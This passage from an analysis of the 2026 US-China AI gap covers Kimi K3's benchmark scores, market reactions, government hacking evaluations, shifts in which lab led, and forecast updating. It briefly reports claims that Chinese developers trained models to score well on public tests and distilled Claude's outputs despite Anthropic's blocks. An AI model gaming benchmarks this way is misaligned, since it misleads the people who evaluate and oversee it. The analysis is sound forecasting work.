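Taboga compared closing prices on 15 and 17 July, the days before and after the release. The Nasdaq 100 fell 3.1%, almost exactly as much as after R1, but the heaviest losses were in a different place.

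| Share, future or index | Change, 15 to 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | −17.1% |
| Alphabet | −6.5% |
| SOX (chip companies) | −5.8% |
| Meta | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | −5.0% |
| Nvidia | −4.6% |
| Amazon | −3.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | −1.8% |
| Tencent | −1.3% |
| Alibaba | −0.7% |
| Microsoft | −0.5% |
| Xiaomi | +3.9% |

Taboga concludes that R1 was news about the cost of making AI, whereas K3 was news that one more company could supply a near-frontier model at about the usual price. That hurt Z.ai and MiniMax most, because they sold similar models and little else. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish open-weight models but have large other businesses, and their shares barely fell or rose.

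These are again raw price changes. At the time, companies were also reporting earnings, investors were already marking down chip shares, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, which may be too thinly traded to show much.

Nvidia's shares fell about a quarter as much as they had after R1. Investors may have learned from the eighteen months in which demand for chips kept growing, but they also had less reason to sell, since Moonshot had not claimed to have trained K3 cheaply. The table is of little use for forecasting which country will lead. Z.ai's 35% loss reflects competition among Chinese companies, and the futures for the two leading American laboratories fell much less.

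Within days of the release, Moonshot paused new subscriptions because it could not serve everyone who wanted to use K3. SemiAnalysis's remark about scarce compute was therefore partly right. Moonshot had enough chips to train a strong model but too few to meet demand for it.

### Estimates of K3's gap

Scaling01 calculated K3's gap a day after the release and got very different results from two indices. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 fell between two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. That put the gap at 1.2 to 1.6 months, with a central estimate of 1.5. Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks" fits this estimate.

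Epoch AI had no official score for K3 on its Capabilities Index (ECI), so scaling01 estimated one in two ways. One was to convert the Artificial Analysis score, s. That index stops at 100 and the ECI has no upper limit, so scaling01 first stretched the scores with the formula

ln(s / (100 − s)),

and then fitted a straight line through the models that had scores on both indices. This gave K3 an ECI of 158.3, with an 80% interval from 154.5 to 162.0. The other way was to apply the ECI's own method to K3's results on eight benchmarks, taken from Epoch AI's early tests and Moonshot's table. This gave 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2.

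Scaling01 preferred the second estimate because it uses K3's actual results. That estimate places K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex, from early February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from early March, for a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The table lists the main estimates from that week.

| Estimate by | Basis | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk | Published rankings | "a matter of weeks" |
| Scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
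| Scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Interconnects | Judgement | 3 to 5 months |
| Scaling01 | Estimated ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Scaling01 | Estimated ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference comes from the subjects tested. K3 was strongest in coding and agent tasks, which made up most of the Artificial Analysis index in July. It was much weaker in mathematics, which counts for more on the ECI. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, K3 scored about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%, according to The Decoder. Scaling01 noted that K3 was also behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath.

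A typical model with K3's score on the Artificial Analysis index would have an ECI of about 158, level with GPT-5.5 from late April, which would put it about three months behind. K3's weaker results on Epoch AI's tests lengthen the gap to about five months. K3's weak subjects therefore account for roughly two months of the difference between the indices, and the rest comes from how far apart each index places the American models.

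K3 may also have done well on public tests because Moonshot trained for them. Ji and Pedone report that some people on social media accused Chinese companies of "benchmaxxing", or training models to score well on standard tests at the expense of general use. Scaling01 thinks the skills the Artificial Analysis index measures are easy to improve this way, because everyone can see what it tests and a program can check many of the answers. If so, the real gap would be longer than 1.5 months.

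Trend lines give longer gaps than comparisons of the nearest models because K3 was brand new, while a line through several Chinese models averages over the waits between releases. Scaling01 suspected that even the ECI figures were too low, since they don't account for how many tokens a model needs or for the time American companies spend on safety testing before release, which might add a month.

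The ECI estimate is less precise than it looks, because its interval puts K3 anywhere from about three to up to eight months behind. At the bottom of the interval, K3 would be barely ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. The range excludes "a matter of weeks" but includes both the Interconnects estimate and Epoch AI's average gap of seven months.

K3's score on the ECI was hardly a surprise. thezvi noted that the preliminary score lay exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, so a forecaster who had extended that line would have predicted it. K3's surprising results were on the Artificial Analysis index and the front-end leaderboard. The best Chinese score on the index had risen from 44 to 57 since April.

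### The hacking tests

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint evaluation of K3 on 23 July. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, which runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the benchmark measures how far a model gets towards a working attack, from triggering a crash to running its own code on the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. K3 never ran its own code on the target, which the leading American models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

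The institutes also ran K3 on The Last Ones, the simulated company network with a 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models finished it six and seven times.

Converting these results into a lag in months would require the scores of older American models on the same tests. The results show that K3 was further behind in hacking than in coding, though it had improved on GLM-5.2, which was only a month older. The institutes ran only a few tests because of the way they had to host K3, and the simulated network has no defenders. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so K3 was compared against abilities that ordinary customers cannot use.

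The Decoder suggests that K3 was weak at hacking because Moonshot had trained it on Claude's answers, and Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests. This would fit the accusations of distillation. A simpler explanation is that Moonshot may not have made hacking a priority, since its 35 benchmarks include no hacking test.

### The rankings from July to December

K3 held third place on the Artificial Analysis index for only a few days. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, which took first place, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts K3 fourth. According to Taboga, some commentators think American companies keep finished models in reserve to answer a rival's release. There is no public evidence for this, and a model that appears days later could already have been scheduled.

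On 1 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 66 points, and Artificial Analysis listed four other American models at 61 or more. K3 was not on that list, so it was at least five points behind the leader. Mozilla's September figure of a three-point gap for the best open model therefore matches the mid-July ranking better than the September one. By mid-September, K3 was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

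Artificial Analysis changed the index several times in these months, so only the differences within each row below are comparable.

| Date in 2026 | Best model | Best Chinese model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 |
| September (version 4.3) | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 53 | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: 44 | 9 |
| Late November (version 5) | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 |

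The lead over K3 grew from three points in July to nine in September, and about half of the increase came from the new tests. The Code, which archived the company's announcement of version 4.3, gives Fable 5 a score of 50. That put Fable 5 six points ahead of K3, up from three in July, although neither model had changed. The other half of the increase came from Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which scored three points higher than Fable 5.

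No similar split is possible for November. Raschka's (2026) snapshots show that version 5 replaced version 4.3.2 between 24 October and 1 November. Version 5 weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability at a quarter each, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Tom's Hardware said Chinese models do badly on the index's hallucination measure. K3's hallucination rate in July was 51%, up from 39% for K2.6. But the measure has a weight of only 5% in version 5, so even if K3.1 Pro hallucinated as often as K3 had, cutting its rate to zero would add less than three points. Most of the 18-point difference has to come from other parts of the index.

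One likely reason is that the best Chinese model in November, K3.1 Pro, was still built on July's K3. It is K3 with further post-training and has the same 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese financial certification exams. K3.1 Pro beat K3 by 3.5 points on that benchmark. Over the same four months, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released new flagships. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*, a page on Moonshot's models, gives K3.1 Pro 46 points, one fewer than Tom's Hardware reported.

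By mid-November K3 had also fallen far down Arena's rankings. The headline "China just erased America's AI lead" was not true in July on the estimated ECI, and it was out of date within about two months on the index that had best supported it.

### How the forecasts of July 2026 stand

The most precise forecasts that month were scaling01's, which extended the trend lines on both indices. They concern two different events:

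- Chinese models would reach an ECI of 161, the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, around 7 March 2027, with a 90% range from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027.
- Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, if the trends continued.

The ECI forecast is still open and looks reasonable. By scaling01's estimate, K3 was 5.5 points short of 161. But if Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K4 are released as late as has been expected since the November rule on renting chips, a Chinese model might not reach 161 until near the end of the forecast range.

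Scaling01 also drew separate lines for the two companies, which gave earlier dates. Moonshot's central date is 23 December 2026, with a range from 7 November to 22 February 2027. Z.ai's is 31 December, with a range extending to 21 April 2027. Without K4, Moonshot can meet its date only if K3.1 Pro or another update has gained about 5.5 points from post-training alone. Both dates are probably too early, because Scaling01 extended the lines of the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, and companies often improve quickly for a while and then slow down. Scaling01 acknowledged this selection problem when discussing why the Chinese companies had improved so fast.

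Even the main forecast will be hard to check because Mythos Preview has no official ECI score. The model's estimated score of 161, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166, was derived by scaling01 from Anthropic's own version of the index. Fable 5 has an official score of 160, so the first Chinese model with an official score of 160 or more would be a clearer test.

The forecast for the Artificial Analysis index looks much worse. It depended on the American lead shrinking, but the lead grew from 3 points in July to 18 in late November. A related projection had Moonshot overtaking Anthropic on the index in February 2027. For that to happen now, Moonshot would have to gain 18 points in under three months while Anthropic gained none. Scaling01 did not trust the index as a measure of general ability, and presented the crossing mainly as a consequence of using it. The version of the index used in the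 forecast no longer exists, so any crossing in 2027 would be on a different test.

scaling01 also argued, less formally, that nobody would have talked about China catching up if Anthropic and OpenAI had released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, which scaling01 presumed were already finished. Both models were public by 3 September, seven weeks after K3, and claims that China was only weeks behind became harder to defend. scaling01 had expected the two models to be "entirely different beasts", but they scored only three points more than Fable 5 on version 4.3 of the index.

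Scaling01 had also left open whether K3 was an outlier or a break in the Chinese trend. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, tied with K3 at 44 points in September, so K3 was not a one-company fluke. But Moonshot's one-month lead over its nearest Chinese rival would also be expected if K3 was an ordinary step along that trend, as its estimated ECI suggested.

The analysts who expected no Chinese model to match Fable 5 before early 2027 may still be right. Gordon, relying mainly on Moonshot's own results, wrote on the day of K3's release that it had proved them wrong by months. In September, GLM-5.3 and K3 were still six points behind Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index.

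## How the lead has passed between companies

American companies have had the best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) every day since 2023, but the lead has often passed from one to another. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The 17 models that took the lead after it, up to June 2026, held it for a median of about seven weeks.

### First place in the United States

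Until ChatGPT appeared, Google looked like the natural leader. Its researchers had invented the Transformer, and it had far more money, data and computing power than OpenAI. But in May 2023, Google's best model on the ECI, PaLM 2-L, was more than 11 points behind GPT-4.

The table shows how first place passed from company to company. The scores are from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, except the last two, which Epoch AI published in November.

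| First place from | Company | Model that took the lead | ECI | Days until another company led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 72 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 136.6 | 194 |
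| 25 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 22 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 147.1 | 216 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 86 |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 67 |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | GPT-6.2 Astra about level from 17 November |

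The median company lead was 84 days. That is longer than the median for models because a company's new model often took the lead from its own previous one. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the leading model had changed 17 times by the summer of 2026, but the leading company only nine times. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, shows 12 changes of leading laboratory up to November, one more than the table.

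OpenAI was in first place on 81% of the days between GPT-4's release and 9 November 2026, Anthropic on 16% and Google on 3%. OpenAI's first lead was its longest, but before November 2026 it always regained first place after losing it.

Some of these changes depend on differences much smaller than the margin of error, which is about three points either way on each score. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, and Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 was one point ahead. Epoch AI's analysis, announced in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) on 8 July, still put GPT-5.5 Pro first, but Fable 5 was ahead again by September because Epoch AI recalculates old scores when it adds tests. If taking first place required winning by more than one point, OpenAI's first lead would have lasted 464 days, until June 2024.

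OpenAI led both Arena and the ECI on 5 December 2024, but on five later dates the company that Arena's voters ranked first did not lead the ECI. Good Judgment Open records Google in first place on Arena on 27 May and 30 September 2025. Google was also first on 14 November 2025, Anthropic in March 2026 and Google again in mid-November 2026. First place on Arena can also change quickly. According to Zero Shot Press's *The November Revolution* (2026), a self-published history, xAI's Grok 4.1 set a record of 1,483 points in November 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 beat it with 1,501 within a day.

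The Artificial Analysis index ranked the companies differently again in autumn 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 took first place on that index from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had been first on the ECI. The leading company differed across the three measures, but it was American in each.

### First place in China

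Chinese companies have overtaken each other more often. The next table shows the best Chinese model on the ECI since May 2024. Epoch AI has no scores for several earlier Chinese models.

| First in China from | Company | Model that took the lead | ECI | Days until another company led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2024 | DeepSeek | V2 | 124.6 | 31 |
| 7 June 2024 | Alibaba | Qwen2-72B | 125.3 | 202 |
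| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek | V3 | 133.1 | 211 |
| 25 July 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 144.8 | 66 |
| 29 September 2025 | DeepSeek | V3.2-Exp | 145.0 | 38 |
| 6 November 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | 25 |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek | V3.2 | 146.5 | 57 |
| 27 January 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 63 |
| 31 March 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 149.4 | 7 |
| 7 April 2026 | Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 150.9 | 13 |
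| 20 April 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.0 | 29 |
| 19 May 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.6 | 58 |
| 16 July 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | Still first in mid-August |

First place in China changed hands 12 times in these 26 months, compared with seven times in the United States. The median Chinese lead lasted about seven weeks. DeepSeek and Alibaba alternated in first place until November 2025, when Moonshot first took the lead. Z.ai has led only once, for 13 days.

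The order of the Chinese leaders is less certain than that of the American ones because their scores are closer together. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had the highest Chinese score in Epoch AI's data from the end of 2025, at 145.3, but a later recalculation lowered it to 143.8, so it does not appear in the table. ByteDance is also missing, although its Dola-Seed 2.0 was the best Chinese model on Arena in March 2026.

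K3's official score is 157.3, between the estimates of 155.5 and 158.3 that scaling01 made the day after K3's release. OpenAI had passed that level on 5 March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Pro, so K3 was a little over four months behind.

### Three forecasts from 2023

In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal document titled "We have no moat. And neither does OpenAI." A moat is whatever protects a company from its competitors. Fortune (2023) reported that Sernau thought Google was losing its edge to open models such as Meta's LLaMA rather than to OpenAI.

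The research firm SemiAnalysis published the leaked text on 4 May. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, stressed that it was one employee's opinion and that neither they nor the other researchers they had asked agreed with it. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, called the text the most interesting writing about LLMs he had seen in a while. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, later said he disagreed with its conclusions.

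Sernau was wrong about who would have the best models. No open-weight model has ever led the ECI, and every leader since the memo has come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Meta came closest in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B was one point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By April 2025, its Llama 4 Maverick was almost 12 points behind the leader, and DeepSeek had the best open model. Sernau's forecast was more accurate about which models people would use. By July 2026, the leading American laboratories' closed models had less than a quarter of the traffic on OpenRouter.

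The cost of training has kept most companies out of the competition, but spending has not decided the order among those that can afford it. This contradicts a common view that scale would protect OpenAI because few rivals could afford to train a model as large as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, took 18 times as much training compute as GPT-4. It scored 137.6, lower than DeepSeek R1, which took about a hundredth as much compute. xAI's Grok 4 may have taken even more compute than GPT-4.5 and still did not take first place. OpenAI's long lead from September 2024 came from a new method, training o1-mini and o1 to reason.

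Google took first place in March 2025, although some people had also concluded in 2023 that it had lost for good. Its first model to pass GPT-4 on the ECI was the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, 14 months after GPT-4's release. (Epoch AI has no score for the February version.) Epoch AI dates the first Chinese model at GPT-4's level to the same month, so one of the richest American companies had taken about as long to catch up as China had. Google fell back after taking the lead, and in August 2026 its best public model was five points behind, before Gemini 4 brought it close to the top again.

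Even a sensible rule for naming the leading company fails quite often. If a forecaster had predicted every day from March 2023 to May 2026 that the company then leading the ECI would also lead it six months later, the forecasts would have been right 66% of the time. Always naming OpenAI would have been right 78% of the time, though on Arena it would have failed on all three 2025 dates above. Naming an American company would have been right every time. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* forecasts the leader at the end of the year by ranking companies on model quality, data, compute, talent and automated research. It mostly uses their present positions, so it is likely to favour companies that are already strong.

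### Why company leads are short

People and knowledge move between American laboratories. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Andrej Karpathy, who also worked at OpenAI, is now there, according to Faster, Please!'s *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?*. Most of the companies train on Nvidia's chips, although Google designs its own, and they rent servers from the same few cloud providers. This makes it hard for one company to keep better hardware than its rivals for long.

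AI companies quickly adopt similar methods. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and by the end of February 2025 Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had all released their own. Chinese companies can copy each other even faster because they publish their model weights and many of their methods, which may be why the lead changes more often among them.

The best ECI score rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 a year after them, so a lead of the same number of points now lasts less than half as long. The Decoder suggests that GPT-4 led for so long because it was an outlier and because competition was less fierce then. Both seem to be true. GPT-4 started about three points above the trend line that Epoch AI later drew, and the line reached GPT-4's score in September 2023, six months after its release. GPT-4 led for a year, and the other six months came from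 rivals being slow.

When companies are close, the order depends heavily on which one released a model last. At 14 points a year, the best score rises about two points in seven weeks, so two equally good companies that take turns releasing models would repeatedly swap first place.

Companies also choose when to release a finished model. If the o3 that OpenAI showed in December 2024 was as good as the version it released in April 2025, Google had its first 22 days in first place only because OpenAI waited. Anthropic may also have been ahead in April 2026, when its partners were using Mythos Preview to find software flaws. The company did not take first place until two months later, with Fable 5.

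Governments can also interrupt a lead. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writes that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release. Customers could not use the top-scoring model until it returned on 1 July. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September at the same price as Fable 5, and Willison called it clearly OpenAI's competitor to Fable.

### Companies and countries

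Most of these mechanisms work better within a country than between countries. American laboratories can hire each other's staff and buy the same chips, while export controls keep many of those chips from Chinese companies. This helps explain how the United States could stay ahead while first place kept moving from one American company to another. A forecaster can therefore name the wrong company and still be right about the country. In January 2026, Good Judgment Open's crowd gave its favourite, Google, a 41% chance of leading Arena that November, but gave the four American companies a combined 88% chance.

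The American lead has sometimes depended on very few companies. Without OpenAI's models, DeepSeek R1 would have had the highest ECI score in the world from 20 January 2025 until Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet five weeks later. This is a rough test, since R1 followed OpenAI's o1 and might have come later without it. In August 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 162.5 and OpenAI's 161.7, followed by China's Moonshot with 157.3 and Google with 157.1. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta were all within about two points of Google. Only two American companies were therefore clearly ahead of China that month. Google's release of Gemini 4 that autumn made the American lead less dependent on Anthropic and OpenAI.

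China has more companies making competitive models, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, thinks this makes surprises harder to foresee. If one or two Chinese companies fail, others can take their place, and new ones keep appearing from unexpected industries. In June 2026, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of the month it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter. Gul also doubts that a single Chinese company will ever overtake the Americans on every measure, and expects different companies to win in different areas, as ByteDance has in AI video.

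Arithmetic supports part of this argument. If four Chinese companies each had an independent 10% chance of a surprise release in the next six months, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. A forecaster who considered each company separately could dismiss all four and still be wrong about China roughly a third of the time.

But the surprises so far came from companies that were already known. Although dozens of Chinese companies make models, only four have led China on the ECI since May 2024. Meituan's LongCat has been popular on OpenRouter, but popularity there depends on price as well as ability, so this does not make Meituan a fifth leader. DeepSeek had already led China in May 2024, eight months before R1, and it took the lead again with V3 in December. Moonshot had taken first place in China three times in the nine months before K3, yet Polymarket traders thought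 it unlikely to have the top Chinese model on Arena that July. Epoch AI calculated its 2024 scores retrospectively, so nobody could have consulted them before R1, but its scores were available before K3.

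## How far one release should move a forecast

DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 both did better than most forecasters had expected, so it was reasonable to revise forecasts after them, but many people revised too far. One reason is that the measured gap between two countries rises and falls depending on when each releases models, even if both improve at a constant pace.

### The effect of release timing

Suppose the follower releases a model every six months, and each one matches the leader's best model of four months earlier. On launch day, the backward-looking gap is four months. The follower's best model then stays the same, so the gap grows by a month every month. It reaches ten months just before the next launch, then drops back to four, for an average of seven. More generally, if the gap on launch day is m months and launches are T months apart, the gap runs from m to m + T and averages m +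 T/2.

The gap between American and Chinese models is smallest on the day a Chinese model launches, and most people measure it then because the model is in the news. Within a week of K3's launch, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". The gap is largest just before a launch, and a week before K3 appeared, SemiAnalysis judged that Chinese laboratories had too little compute to reach the frontier.

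The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows how large this effect was in July 2026. On 15 July, the best Chinese score was 153.6, from Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and OpenAI had passed that level seven months earlier. The next day, K3 scored 157.3, which OpenAI had passed in early March, so the gap fell to a little over four months. If no Chinese model has scored higher since, the gap on 5 December is nine months. On this measure, the passage of time alone could produce the nine-month gap that Tom's Hardware forecast in November.

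China's gap should usually swing less than in the six-month example, because several companies take turns releasing models. A different company took first place in China about every two months between May 2024 and July 2026. With launches two months apart, the average gap is only a month above the minimum. Actual swings have been larger because some releases, like K3, improved on the previous Chinese best much more than others. Epoch AI's daily gaps have ranged from 4 to 14 months since 2023.

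An American launch immediately widens the gap in points but leaves the gap in months unchanged, because it doesn't change the date on which the United States reached the follower's level. K3 went from three points behind on the Artificial Analysis index to nine by September, partly because of American launches, while its gap in months grew only by the weeks that had passed.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on LessWrong, avoids most of the timing problem by measuring how long gaps lasted before open models closed them. It divides each benchmark into score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. In the six-month example, closed models first crossed the thresholds between four and ten months before the new open model did, so the average gap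 is seven months even though every observation falls on a launch day. One data point gave Kimi K2.5 a gap of ten months, which puzzled a reader. The model was less than ten months behind, but it had closed a gap that had lasted about ten months.

Launch-day news also has a selection problem, because the most striking result is the one likely to make headlines. If the true gap is seven months and ten leaderboards each measure it with an independent error of about three months, their average will be close to seven, but the smallest of the ten will typically be about two and a half. Readers heard much more about K3 ranking first for front-end coding than about it ranking ninth on a general text leaderboard, though both rankings appear in The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*.

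### A worked update

A forecaster who already has an estimate should combine it with the new reading and give more weight to whichever is more precise. If "give or take" means one standard deviation, the true value lies within that distance of the estimate about two times in three. The rule for normally distributed errors is then

new estimate = old estimate + w × (reading − old estimate), where w = s² / (s² + r²).

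Here s is the uncertainty of the old estimate and r is the uncertainty of the reading. The example starts from CAISI's May 2026 estimate of eight months, give or take three. The two readings are rounded from scaling01's calculations for K3 the day after its announcement, and their uncertainties are chosen for illustration.

| Reading on launch day | Weight w | New estimate | New uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
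| Artificial Analysis index: 1.5 months, give or take 3 | 9 / (9 + 9) = 0.5 | 8 − 0.5 × 6.5 = 4.75 months | 2.1 months |
| ECI: 5 months, give or take 1 | 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9 | 8 − 0.9 × 3 = 5.3 months | 0.9 months |

The index reading is more than twice as far from the old estimate as the ECI reading, but it moves the estimate only slightly further and leaves the forecaster much less certain than the ECI reading does. Simply adopting the 1.5 months would mean treating an imprecise reading as exact and discarding everything known before.

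The calculation assumes that the errors are normally distributed, that the reading's error is independent of the old estimate's, and that neither is biased. The last assumption is doubtful for the index, which hardly tested the subjects in which K3 was weakest. Those subjects account for about two months of the difference between the two readings. Adding two months gives a reading of 3.5 months and a new estimate of 5.75 months.

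An uncertainty of one month may also be too small for the ECI reading. Scaling01's 90% interval for K3's score corresponds to a gap of roughly three to eight months, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.5 months. Using that value, the new estimate would be 5.6 months.

Combining the two readings would give about 5 months if their errors were independent. They are not, because both readings include K3's results on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, so combining them would count those results twice.

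The rule also requires the old estimate and the reading to describe the same thing. CAISI's eight months compared a newly released model with older American ones, so it was close to a launch-day figure and the example can use it directly. If the eight months were instead an average over the release cycle, the forecaster would first have to add half the time between launches to the reading:

| Reading | 8 months was a launch-day gap | 8 months was an average, launches every 2 months | 8 months was an average, launches every 6 months |
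|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months, give or take 3 | 4.75 | 5.25 | 6.25 |
| 5 months, give or take 1 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 8.0 |

In the bottom right cell, the estimate doesn't move. A forecaster who expected an average gap of eight months and a launch every six months would have expected a gap of five months on launch day, which matches K3's ECI reading exactly.

All these figures estimate the gap in July 2026. A forecast for July 2027 should usually move less, because part of a surprise tends to fade, as R1's did during 2025. If half of the move from 8 to 5.3 months faded within a year, the July 2027 forecast would be about 6.7 months. Half is only an assumption, since one or two cases are too few to estimate the fading rate well.

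### Which facts justify a lasting revision

A lasting revision needs evidence that the follower's rate of progress has changed relative to the leader's, and one model can provide little such evidence. Scaling01 counts one or perhaps two changes of trend in AI over about five years. The first came with reasoning models in the autumn of 2024, and the second, more arguable, came in November 2025, when models became much better at acting as agents. Neither resulted from larger models, so scaling01 doubted that K3's size would change the trend.

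Growth rates on the ECI also favoured China less than the launch-day rankings did. By scaling01's calculation, Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year, OpenAI 14.3 and Z.ai 16.2. Anthropic was gaining 18.1, or 25 if the estimated score of its unreleased Mythos Preview counted. At these rates, Z.ai would gain 1.9 points a year on OpenAI and need more than four years to close a gap of eight points, and it would never catch Anthropic.

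The strongest evidence that the rate had changed came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found that open models had moved closer to the frontier in hacking since 2025. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* quotes a technology executive who concluded that soon "there won't be a gap at all". AISI had warned against such projections. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap had grown since R1 on a wider set of tests. These results do not establish that Chinese models are catching up faster in general.

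The gap in months can also shrink because the leader speeds up. thezvi put K3 about six months behind and wrote that the months "are denser now". A follower 9.3 points behind is eight months behind when the leader gains 14 points a year, but would be just over six months behind if the leader gained 18. An analyst should check the gap in points on an unchanged test before calling a smaller gap in months a Chinese gain.

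A new method can justify a lasting revision if it helps the follower more than the leader. Moonshot credits part of K3's 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2 to two changes in how information passes through the model, Kimi delta attention and attention residuals. If American laboratories had gained nothing in the meantime, the 2.5-fold gain would shorten the Chinese lag by about four months under the lag formula, assuming effective compute grows 15-fold a year. But a gain of that size is ordinary for a year, so the Americans had probably gained at least as much.

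Published methods also help competitors. The British think tank RUSI predicted in *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, its commentary on R1, that Western companies would build on DeepSeek's techniques with more computing power. Much of K3's improvement came from its size, though, and thezvi thought it would be a while before Moonshot could make another jump that large. A one-off increase in size makes Chinese models better but doesn't show that they will keep improving faster.

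Repeated good results on tests that developers have not seen are better evidence than a high rank on a public leaderboard. *How far behind are open models?* used about 110 data points from eight private and nine public benchmarks, and found that open models trailed by 8 to 10 months on the private ones and 4 to 6 months on the public ones. The difference is probably because developers of open models train towards public tests, deliberately or not.

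The estimated gap on private tests may be somewhat too large. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. The analysis also counts FrontierMath as a private test, although OpenAI had access to most of its problems. But closed laboratories get more feedback from business customers, so the gap on real work could be larger than on any benchmark. A forecaster who saw several Chinese companies come within two or three months of the leaders on private tests would have reason to revise the forecast a great deal. The government tests of K3's hacking ability in July suggested a larger gap.

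If Chinese developers lost access to American models, that could justify a lasting change in forecasts towards a longer gap between the two countries. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports an estimate by Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, that the gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In a study the article cites, a small DeepSeek model scored 45.8% on a mathematics test, up from 14.6%, after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. Anthropic said its new defences had cut the data harvested from its models by 90% to 99% but might not work permanently, so forecasters should wait to see whether Chinese releases slow down.

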